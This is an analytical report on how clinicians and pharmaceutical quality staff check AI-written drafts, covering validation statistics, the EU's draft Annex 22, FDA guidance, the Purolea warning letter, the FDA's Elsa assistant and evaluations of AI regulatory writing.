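Clinicians on online forums say they still have to check the drafts that AI produces. Atiku and colleagues, who developed the idea of oversight asymmetry, studied Reddit discussions posted between 2021 and April 2026. Of the 64 threads they kept, only seven were mainly about AI documentation or communication. Their account of checking is based on four of these, three from a medical forum and one from a health information technology forum.

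People in these threads said AI made drafting faster, but that they still had to check the text against its sources and correct it. Some described going back to recover clinical reasoning that a summary had left out, though the evidence for this is mainly one post and its replies. In two other threads, people predicted that employers would respond to faster drafting by giving staff more work, without allowing for the time checking takes.

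The researchers could not verify who the contributors were, and people with a complaint may be more likely to post. The threads are good evidence that some people do this work, but not of how long it takes.

O'Kane and colleagues found few measurements of the effort that editing requires. In one simulation they cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing 20 notes would take an hour and a half. A scribe could still save time if writing the notes from scratch would take longer, but the saving depends on how thoroughly the clinician checks, so a clinic that measures only the time spent on notes could mistake less checking for greater efficiency.

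### Logs compared with self-report

Editing logs and clinicians' own accounts have different blind spots.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editing logs | How many words clinicians change in everyday work | Reading that leads to no change, the reason for an edit, and errors that nobody noticed |
| Physicians' ratings of their own drafts | Errors they notice when asked, and how serious they consider them | Errors they overlook, and whether they corrected the others |
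| Voluntary comments | Specific problems soon after they happen | Errors that clinicians correct without commenting |
| Surveys and interviews | Reasons for editing, and checking that leaves no trace | Habits that people misremember or don't want to admit |

Logs are the better evidence of how much clinicians change, because they don't depend on memory or honesty. But the UC Davis figures cover only 13% of the notes in the pilot, all by volunteers, and come from the company that sold the scribe. Logs also don't show why clinicians made a change. Without the interviews at Irvine, a hospital might assume that every change to a diagnosis corrected an error, when the doctor may have been adding detail for an insurer.

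Clinicians have a professional duty to review what they sign, so they have a reason to overstate how much they check. The Romanian average of 70.3% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The finding that checking is incomplete is more believable than the exact percentage, since few people would falsely claim to check less than they do.

Both kinds of evidence show that clinicians vary a lot in how much they edit or check drafts. At UC Davis, the highest average edit rate was 36 times the lowest, and the Romanian users differed widely in how much checking they reported. A hospital-wide average can therefore hide the difference between clinicians who rewrite most of their drafts and those who barely change them.

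Wrong medication details and statements attributed to the wrong person appear in the UC Davis ratings, the Irvine interviews and the comments that Dai and colleagues analysed. This overlap makes it more likely that these problems are widespread, although all three sources come from Californian researchers and two involve the same scribe.

None of these studies of AI drafts measured how many errors remained after sign-off. The dictation study could measure this because its researchers compared the signed notes with the recordings.

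## Rules and validation methods made for predictable software

Drug and device companies used software long before language models existed, and regulators expect them to validate it, which means documenting tests that show it does what its intended use requires. The usual methods suit deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. They fit language models poorly, so official rules for AI drafts depend heavily on the person who signs them.

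### Validating a deadline calculator

In an invented example, a clean mixing vessel may stand for 72 hours before operators have to clean it again, and a program calculates the deadline. The company first writes down the requirement that the program add 72 hours to the time cleaning ended. A tester then writes scripts with expected results. If cleaning ended at 8:00 on 1 March, the program should show 8:00 on 4 March. Other scripts cover awkward dates, such as the end of February in a leap year. A colleague approves the scripts before testing starts, so nobody can adjust an expected result to match the program's output.

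The tester runs the test scripts on one fixed version, say 4.2, and records every result. The program then comes under change control, which means that if the supplier releases version 4.3, someone has to assess what changed and decide which tests to repeat before anyone installs it. An audit trail automatically logs who entered or altered each record and when, and an electronic signature links each approval to a named person. US regulations known as Part 11 set the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones.

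A few dozen tests can justify confidence in thousands of deadlines because the same few lines of code calculate them all. Faults also tend to stay fixed. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives the example of a manufacturer's spreadsheet for tracking faulty products. During testing, typing text into a field meant for numbers caused an error. The manufacturer made the field accept only numbers, and the spreadsheet passed when tested again.

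If a language model copies a soaking time from the wrong vessel's procedure, the company can reword the prompt, but it then has to test again to find out how often the mistake still happens and whether the new wording causes others.

### What changes when the software writes text

The company has to list what a correct cleaning procedure contains, such as the detergent, its concentration, the soaking time and the places to swab, because nobody can test a requirement that says only "Write a correct cleaning procedure". Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, recommends defining the task narrowly. A tool that finds and summarises earlier deviations (departures from procedure) needs different evidence from one that decides what caused a new deviation.

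Expected results are harder to write because a correct draft can take many forms. "Soak for 30 minutes" and "leave the detergent in the vessel for half an hour" mean the same thing, but a script that compares them word for word would fail one of them. A tester can check for a list of required facts instead, but this would miss an unexpected addition, such as an extra rinse with the wrong solvent. A person or another model still has to judge the draft, and results vary with the judge and the instructions. In the three-scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes with an error more than tripled when the same judge was told to include minor and arguable errors.

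A pass also means less when outputs vary, because the model may write 30 minutes in the test and 10 minutes the next day. Some models have a setting that makes them choose the most likely continuation each time, which removes much of this variation. But engineers seldom give a model exactly the same request twice, and a small change in the wording or the source documents can change the answer. The setting also doesn't stop a model from making the same error every time, such as always writing 10 minutes instead of 30.

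Drapeau points out that a supplier hosting the model can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. Change control can't work if the customer doesn't know about the change. A test report by an NHS digital centre in south-west England, quoted in *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), found that the accuracy of scribe products was "not consistent over time" because suppliers regularly updated the underlying algorithms. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes or to keep an old version available, though probably not forever.

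An audit trail for an AI draft has to include the prompt, the source documents, the model version and the unedited text. Even with all of these, running the model again may not reproduce the draft. If a reviewer asks the model why it wrote a figure such as "10 minutes", it will generate an explanation that may not describe how it produced the figure. Electronic signatures work as they did before, and people can still sign a document without reading it.

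A tool can be validated even if its results vary. As Drapeau notes, drug companies already validate living-cell tests, which give different results from one run to the next. They measure the variation and set limits on it. A company could do the same for a language model by estimating how often its drafts fail, but this takes far more runs than most people would expect.

### How many clean runs are enough?

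Suppose a model produces a faulty draft with probability *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* good drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* if that chance is no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
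| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation. The first row uses the same calculation that gave 29 conversations for the Ontario scribe test.

A model that gets 2% of its drafts wrong has a 30% chance of passing a test of 59 runs without an error (0.98⁵⁹). A hospital that used this model to draft 1,000 notes a day would receive about 20 faulty drafts daily. If one test run fails, the company needs 93 runs in total, not 59, to support the same claim that the error rate is below 5%.

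Someone also has to judge every draft, and a judge can miss errors just as a reviewer can. If the judge notices only half of the faulty drafts, 59 runs with no faults found support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%. At 10 minutes per draft, judging 3,000 drafts would take 500 hours. The company may have to repeat much of this work after a supplier update.

The formula also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the work the model will do. Running one prompt 59 times shows how consistently the model handles that prompt, but little about how it handles others. For example, a model might copy a soaking time from a similar vessel whenever the manual doesn't give one. If every manual in the test gives a soaking time, even 3,000 runs without an error will not reveal the problem.

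Survey statisticians have a rough correction for results that come in groups:

effective runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of runs per group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a company tests 30 vessels 100 times each. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below about 1.1%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as only 30, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. The company can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, so it has to assume a value. Testing more vessels is usually a better use of time than repeating tests on the same ones.

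### Europe's draft Annex 22

*Annex 22*, a draft annex on artificial intelligence to the European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, was published for consultation in July 2025. EU regulators worked on the text with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, so the rules could spread well beyond Europe.

The draft covers "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only deterministic models that stop learning before use in these applications. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them in non-critical work if qualified, trained staff are responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose.

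It isn't clear whether drafting the cleaning procedure counts as critical work. A wrong soaking time can leave residue in the next product, but the model only proposes text, and the quality unit decides whether to approve it. The draft annex probably doesn't allow language models to draft the procedure at all, because it accepts human review as a safeguard only in work that is already non-critical.

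For the models it does accept, the annex allows companies to test less if a person reviews the output and makes the final decision. The company must then include that person's responsibility in the description of the intended use, keep records, and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

The escaped-error formula shows how much testing such a review could replace. Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed documents contain a serious error. With no review, it needs 2,995 clean runs. If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, up to 5 in 1,000 drafts can contain one, so 598 clean runs are enough. If they catch only 40%, it needs 1,796. A company that has never measured its reviewers' detection rate therefore can't tell how much testing it can safely drop.

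Reviewers can't catch some errors by checking one output at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that rated how serious each deviation was. The tool had learned from a factory making sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where those words were missing, it rated every deviation as low or medium, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved each rating because each looked reasonable. The client noticed the pattern only after comparing several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account, but the mechanism is plausible, and reading each rating more carefully might not have helped.

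Some of the annex's other requirements would be hard to meet with a language model even if regulators lifted the exclusion. Test data must be independent of the training data, but a customer usually can't inspect the supplier's training data, which may include cases similar to those in the test. The annex also suggests that a model should return "undecided" when its confidence is low. Drapeau objects that a language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence, because the probability describes the wording, not the facts.

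The annex also states that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is sensible, but Drapeau doubts that most organisations have measured how often their own staff make mistakes.

### The exclusion comes back into question

The consultation closed in October 2025 after drawing about 1,300 comments. The responses suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's notice for a workshop on the annex. Experts presented their evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July.

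The agency asked mainly about guardrails, which are technical limits and checks placed around a model. It wanted to know how reliably they catch invented content, how much human oversight companies would still need, and how guardrails could stay effective after a model update. It also asked whether no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry or professional association to lead each of the six topics, although the agency had also invited academics and other regulators.

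Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' working group, was interviewed by O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. He said the drafters could either keep the test of whether a model is deterministic or consider its effect on product quality and patient safety and how well a company can reduce the risk.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February the agency had expected to finalise it by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The exclusion of language models is therefore still a proposal, though some publications treat it as settled. Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*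 that the annex "mandates" deterministic behaviour.

### The case for judging by risk

IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) sets out the drug industry's case against the exclusion. IFPMA is the international association of research-based drug companies, which would benefit from looser rules. IFPMA calls the draft prescriptive and restrictive, and points out that EU annexes are regulation and not just advice. It would prefer regulators to start from existing rules on quality risk and computerised systems, and add requirements only for hazards those rules don't cover.

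A good argument for this approach is that whether a model is deterministic is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. A deterministic model that always accepts cracked vials can do far more harm than a language model that suggests clearer wording for a training slide. IFPMA also argues that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people. Procedure writers make mistakes too, and a ban on AI drafts doesn't prevent those mistakes. If a model made half as many errors as the engineers it assists, the ban could make medicines less safe.

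But a company can't show that its model is better than people unless it has figures for human error. IFPMA accepts that someone would have to measure how well people perform before setting a fair standard for AI.

IFPMA also calls manufacturing a "safe space" for AI, partly because factory data is mostly not personal. That matters for privacy but has little to do with errors such as a wrong soaking time.

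IFPMA concedes that human oversight may erode, and that automation bias may be more common with language models because their output seems human. It proposes training reviewers and making their responsibility clear. But training did not prevent automation bias in the older research, or fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from bad advice. A risk-based rule would suit the real hazards better than a test of determinism, but if it relies mainly on trained reviewers, it should be backed by evidence that they catch the errors.

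Drapeau suggests borrowing the aseptic process simulation, a test used in factories that make sterile products. Operators replace the medicine with a liquid in which microbes can grow, then carry out the whole filling process. If microbes grow in the containers, the process has failed, whether the fault lay with the room, the equipment or someone's technique. A company could similarly test a particular reviewer with a particular model version on a particular task, and repeat the test when any of these changes. However, errors in a draft are harder to spot than growth in a container, and they are easy to count only if the testers already know where they are.

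### The FDA's approach

The FDA's software assurance guidance, finalized in its current form on 3 February 2026, is more flexible than Annex 22. It applies to software, explicitly including AI tools, that medical device makers use in production or quality management. It does not cover drug manufacturing, and its recommendations are not binding.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer first identifies what each software function is for, then considers what would happen if that function failed. A function carries high process risk if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. For high-risk functions, the manufacturer might use detailed scripts with expected results and have someone independent approve the test plan. For other functions, a tester may be able to explore the software without a script. Evidence from the supplier and monitoring during use can also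 reduce the amount of testing.

A human check can lower a software function's risk rating. In one of the FDA's examples, software orders materials and sends them to the production line. The FDA regards this function as high-risk if the software also checks the materials, but not if a qualified person checks them before use, because that person should reject a wrong delivery.

The same argument is weaker when a device maker applies it to AI-drafted procedures, even though the quality unit checks them before use. Someone checking a delivery can compare the container's label with the order, but a reviewer reading "soak for 10 minutes" may have nothing that shows it should be 30. The human check should lower the risk rating only if reviewers have the means to notice the error and there is some evidence that they do.

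*AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025) describes a separate FDA draft for medicines from January 2025. The draft proposes judging whether an AI model's output is credible for one defined use when that output supports a regulatory decision about a drug. Neither document moves responsibility away from the company. In an April 2026 warning letter, the FDA cited a drug manufacturer whose quality unit had not adequately reviewed AI-generated documents.

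### Official guidance on scribes

Rules for clinical notes come from many bodies. In a paper published in October 2026, Atiku analysed 74 official English-language documents. Only 13 were directly about scribes or AI-written clinical notes, and the other 61 covered related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and public-sector AI. The search ended in May 2026 and left out advice from professional associations such as the British Medical Association, because they are not regulators. One person did all the coding, which makes the interpretation less certain, although the paper includes a supporting extract for every coding decision it kept.

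The scribe documents agreed most clearly that a clinician must check the draft. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health expects clinicians to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". A hospital trust in Devon promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". Several also describe what can go wrong. A Welsh health board warns that "does" can turn into "does not". The Australian safety commission warns of invented diagnoses and of "medication" becoming "mediation". NHS England mentions automation bias.

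The documents give much less detail about how to check. As Atiku points out, they don't settle whether the clinician should compare the draft with memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's own account. Few indicate how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect time for it, and they differ on what evidence of review to keep. A clinician who skims each note for 20 seconds and one who replays parts of the recording could both claim to have followed most of this guidance.

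Before an organisation introduces an AI scribe, NHS England expects it to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, assess data protection and set up monitoring. These steps can keep out a badly designed product, but they can't show whether a particular patient's note is correct. Atiku also found little guidance on when staff should report a documentation error as an incident, so a clinic could see the same mistake every week without reporting it to anyone outside.

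### Transcripts, summaries and unreviewed text

According to Atiku, NHS England advised in its April 2025 guidance that a product that only produces an easily verified transcript is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is. NHS Scotland took a firmer interim position in July 2025, placing summarising tools in at least Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, and often in Class II.

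The legal distinction between transcripts and summaries also makes sense for checking. A reader can compare a transcript with the recording sentence by sentence. A summary involves choices about what matters, and if it omits a penicillin rash, nothing in it shows the clinician that the rash is missing. An update that adds summaries or suggested billing codes can change a product's legal status after purchase. The Welsh health board warned that hospitals that sign contracts before a product's status is clear could end up with tools that are "unusable until certified".

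Classing software as a medical device adds requirements for evidence and monitoring, but the clinician still has to check each note. NHS testers in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product they tried, and concluded that clinicians must always check the summaries before saving them.

In guidance from January 2026, Ontario's privacy commissioner called for scribe systems to flag content that nobody has reviewed and to prevent its disclosure until someone has verified it. Without a flag, an unreviewed draft in the record can look the same as a finished note.

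A flag can stop a draft from reaching another clinician by accident. But it can't show how carefully a doctor reviewed the draft, because the doctor removes the flag whether they read every line or click straight through. Manitoba's guidance adds a label naming the scribe that generated the note, so later readers at least know where the text came from.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a general rule on human oversight in Article 14. Suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name.

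The article applies only to high-risk systems, and many drafting tools probably fall outside that group. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes triaging emergency patients, but not writing visit notes or manufacturing procedures. Under the Act as adopted, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Most Class I devices don't need one. One scribe could therefore be high-risk and another not, even if they produce similar notes, because their makers classified them differently.

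The rules also start later than they would have under the original Act. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Even where Article 14 applies, it requires only that people be able to oversee the system, and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have. Being aware of automation bias may also do little to prevent it.

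### Why the signer stays responsible

Regulators have reasons for leaving responsibility with the person who signs. Patients and inspectors need someone who can answer for a document, and software can't. The Medical Council of New Zealand states that a doctor's registration "cannot be transferred" to an AI system. Clinicians were already responsible for notes they dictated or a secretary typed, so the rule for AI drafts continues an old one. The clinician was also at the visit, and can notice errors that the supplier and the hospital's managers could not.

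The same reasoning applies in a factory. Drapeau argues that people can share the work of writing a document with a model, but not the responsibility for signing it. A quality unit that could blame the supplier for a wrong soaking time would have less reason to check.

Atiku criticizes these rules for making the signer answerable without ensuring that the signer can review the text properly. Atiku calls the arrangement a "drafting fiction", by analogy with a legal fiction, because everyone treats the AI text as provisional until a clinician approves it and then treats it as a reliable record, regardless of how it was checked. The rule is workable if clinicians have the time and tools for a proper review, but otherwise it mainly determines who is blamed. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable standard of checking, set aside time for it, and require monitoring of how well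 scribes work for people with different accents and speech.

Detailed rules could have drawbacks. Requiring two minutes of review for every note would be too long for a repeat prescription and too short for a patient with ten medicines, and reviewers can click through a compulsory checklist without doing the checks. Regulators may also reasonably hesitate to require a method when nobody has shown which one catches the most errors.

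Regulators can keep the signer responsible for the note and also hold the organisation responsible for the conditions of review. The draft Annex 22 partly does this, as it calls for companies to monitor how consistently their reviewers perform. A hospital could do something similar without a new law by checking a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

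## Cases from drug companies and regulators

Holding the signer responsible for a document does not ensure that anyone checks the draft. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write its manufacturing documents and had not reviewed them adequately. FDA staff have also reported invented or incorrect text from the agency's own AI assistant.

### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

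Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025 and issued warning letter 320-26-58, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. According to the letter, the company told investigators it had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records. An AI agent is a tool that can carry out a task in several steps. A specification sets the limits a product or ingredient must meet, and a master production record is the template staff copy for each batch. A mistake in either can affect every batch, just as the wrong soaking time in the cleaning procedure can.

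The letter's section on AI relies mainly on two rules from Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which covers food and drugs. The first, 21 CFR 211.22(c), makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It applies whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The FDA told Purolea that a company using AI to help create documents must make sure they are accurate and comply with good manufacturing practice (GMP). It said Purolea had broken 211.22(c) by not reviewing the documents AI helped create.

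The second rule, 21 CFR 211.100, requires written production procedures designed to give drugs the qualities they are supposed to have. The FDA takes this to include process validation, in which a manufacturer shows that its process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. Purolea had distributed its drugs without validating its process. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

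### What a review of the documents would have missed

Purolea failed to check what the AI wrote or notice what it left out. A careful reviewer could have checked the text by comparing each document with a reliable source, such as the official standard for an ingredient. That comparison might not have revealed the missing validation, because every written procedure could have been accurate even though nobody had planned the validation study. To notice the gap, a reviewer would need to know what the law requires from a source other than the AI.

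The FDA's instructions for future use of AI deal better with the first problem. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces. A reviewer who has never heard of process validation could clear every document without noticing that the validation is missing. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which is more likely to reveal a missing requirement.

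The remark about the AI agent is the company's own explanation, and it may be partly an excuse. The FDA did not publish the prompts or the agent's answers, so readers can't tell whether Purolea ever asked the agent what the company had to do before selling a product. The public version of the letter also redacts details of the agents and identifies no specific false statement in the AI-written documents. The letter is good evidence that the company did not review those documents properly, but not of how many mistakes they contained.

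Purolea also had many problems that had little to do with AI. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company sold products without testing them for harmful microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at high risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. The FDA also classed its shingles and genital herpes products as unapproved new drugs.

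The quality unit also did not make sure anyone reviewed batch records before products went on sale. Staff normally fill in these records during production, so the poor review was not limited to text written by AI. A company run this way might have skipped process validation even without AI, and a competent quality unit using the same agent might have noticed the omission.

According to Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a GMP deficiency. It does not ban AI, and the FDA is willing to let Purolea use it again with proper review. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney with a consistent view, that the agency is not against AI.

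### Elsa, the FDA's own assistant

The FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, on 2 June 2025, and described it as a tool for everyone from scientific reviewers to investigators. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that some employees considered it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

Later that month, the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate". He later clarified that this applied when staff used Elsa with document libraries and it had to cite documents, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a report by the professional society for regulatory specialists. Without a library, he said, Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model. About 6,000 staff were using it each week, for tasks including reviewing applications and removing private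 details from reports of side effects.

In July, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three found Elsa useful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies. Staff also tested it with basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, and got wrong answers. NBC Palm Springs (2025), which carried CNN's text, adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed.

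An FDA spokesperson said that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool. The agency did not tell Gizmodo which details were wrong. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary.

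The employees' accounts contradict Walsh's broader claim but not necessarily the narrower one, because the employees may have used Elsa without a document library. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, later acknowledged that language models "inherently hallucinate" and said the agency had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

That statement appears in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. NOTUS also interviewed a reviewer who had stopped using Elsa for some letters to drug companies. The letters cited FDA guidance, and Elsa tended to invent guidance documents. One invented document was believable enough that colleagues searched the FDA's network for it. At the time, Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude model.

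An invented document is one of the easier errors to catch, because a search for it will find nothing. But a reviewer who already believes the citation may not search for it. None of these news reports describes an invented study affecting a decision about a drug.

Walsh's defence was partly that FDA staff would recognise wrong answers, and that work passed through several layers of review, so the agency was unlikely to issue anything unreviewed. Those checks may well stop some errors, but extra reviewers add little if they all miss the same ones.

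### How an answer can misstate a real document

Tools that answer questions from a document library usually search it first. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the question into numbers and finds the passages with the closest numbers. A language model then writes an answer using those passages, and the tool lists the documents they came from. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented sources less likely, but the search can select the wrong passage, and the model can misstate what a passage says.

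In an invented example, a guidance document allows a company to omit a study if its earlier trials included enough older patients. The tool answers that the company may omit the study and links to the correct document, but it leaves out the condition. A reviewer who checks only that the document exists would accept the answer.

*Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a generative AI search tool made errors. Researchers from the FDA and IBM tested an IBM product, not Elsa. They loaded 711 FDA guidance documents into it and asked 112 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers. An analyst had prepared the expected answers from the documents, and three clinical experts scored the tool's answers against them. The project began in September 2023, so the model is now several generations old.

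| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 78 | 69.6% |
| Partly correct | 19 | 17.0% |
| Some incorrect information, or nothing relevant | 15 | 13.4% |

The tool cited the correct document for 89.2% of the questions, or about 100, but only 78 answers were correct and complete. At least 22 answers must therefore have been wrong or incomplete despite citing the correct document. The citations were more reliable for finding the source than for judging whether an answer was right.

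Proestel and colleagues also looked for the causes of the 15 worst answers. Eight came from retrieving the wrong document or section, three from failures to extract text from the files, and three from poor or confusing wording. They classed only one as a hallucination, which they defined as a clearly false statement that the text did not support. By that definition, a tool that rarely hallucinates could still be wrong quite often.

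One answer about "safety reports" was correct for reports about drugs already on the market but wrong for reports made before approval. The tool did not prompt the user to specify which kind they meant. Four of the nine questions about tables also produced answers in the lowest category. These mistakes occurred even though the researchers had set the model to its most predictable mode.

The experts agreed only moderately when they scored the answers separately (kappa 0.55), so another group might have produced somewhat different figures. Proestel and colleagues concluded that the tool was more reliable at finding documents than at answering questions. They suggested showing the relevant passage beside each answer, which would make errors easier to spot. They did not measure how long checking took or whether reviewers would catch the errors.

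### Elsa 4.0

The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026. The agency says it can generate documents, analyse data, search the web through a secure service and run agents that staff customise. The FDA also combined more than 40 sources of application data into a platform called HALO and began connecting it to Elsa, so staff would no longer have to upload documents to each chat. This should help with the complaint that Elsa could not access the files reviewers needed.

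Access to more documents could also make some searches harder. Proestel and colleagues expected a larger library to contain more terms with several meanings, such as "safety reports". Newer models and better search software may compensate for this, but the FDA gave no accuracy figures when it announced Elsa 4.0. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* that it is still unclear to what extent Elsa may invent citations or misrepresent findings.

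The FDA said that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. That is a demanding standard for a tool that can search the agency's records and write whole documents, and the FDA did not explain in its announcement how staff meet it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how well regulatory reviewers catch errors in AI-written text. Proestel and colleagues tested the answers but did not test the people who would rely on them.

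Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that Makary and Walsh, two of Elsa's main advocates, had since left the agency, along with the acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. In December 2025, the FDA had announced plans to use more AI agents in reviews and inspections, which would give staff more kinds of output to check.

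### Study reports and drug applications

Drug companies use language models to draft documents that regulators review, such as the clinical study report, which gives a full account of a trial's methods and results. In Clinical Trials Arena's *Can AI replace medical writers?*, Chris Meier of Boston Consulting Group estimates the quality of AI drafts at 80% to 90% and says that human oversight "can easily" raise it to 100%, which would require reviewers to catch every error.

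Two published evaluations give more detail about what reviewers would have to correct. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at Pfizer in which six technology companies generated the safety sections of study reports. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, by staff of the drug company Takeda and the software company Weave, reports a test of summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two drug applications.

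| Evaluation | Model | Who checked the drafts | What they compared them with | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landman and colleagues | Mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, August to October 2023 | 17 Pfizer staff, including statisticians and medical writers | Tables of trial results and the original reports | Pfizer expected a 20% saving but did not measure it |
| *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* | GPT-4 Turbo, late 2024 | One regulatory writer, with comments from an expert panel | Study reports for each application | Drafting took 3.7 and 2.6 hours; nobody timed the corrections |

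Pfizer gave the contestants material from past trials to develop their tools, then 24 hours to write safety sections for 22 reports they had not seen. Its raters did not know which company had produced each draft. They checked whether the tables supported each claim, and software compared the wording with the original reports.

The six tools differed more in factual accuracy than on any other measure, including scores for matching words and numbers. Matching words is a poor test of accuracy because "five patients died" and "six patients died" differ by only one word. One contestant's specially trained model scored better on the automated measures but produced hallucinations and incorrect summaries.

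Landman and colleagues published scores comparing the tools but did not publish how many errors remained in each draft. They found that tools extracted data much more accurately when people could step in at intermediate stages, such as while the software was reading tables. Correcting a misread table at that point may prevent several false statements later. The contest used very old models, but this advantage could still apply to newer ones.

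In the Takeda test, some drafts gave the wrong start time for an effect, 11 hours instead of 7, or described a measurement as rising when it had fallen. Others reported a link between dose and effect that did not exist. The drafts still scored above 89% for correctness in every section. They scored much lower for completeness, with toxicology summaries at 32% in one application and 59% in the other.

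The Takeda team reported finding no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to accept given its own results. Before the test, it defined such an error as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. One of its examples was leaving out the required analysis of dose formulation, which checks that the mixture given to the animals contained the intended amount of drug. The drafts left this analysis out every time.

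Its other example was giving the wrong "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which a study finds no harmful effect. The drafts assigned such levels to experiments on cells or tissue outside the body, where the measure does not apply. The assessor may have thought these mistakes would not mislead a regulator, and the expert panel said no single error would necessarily prevent acceptance. Even so, a company that read only the main result could conclude that its reviewers had little serious work to do.

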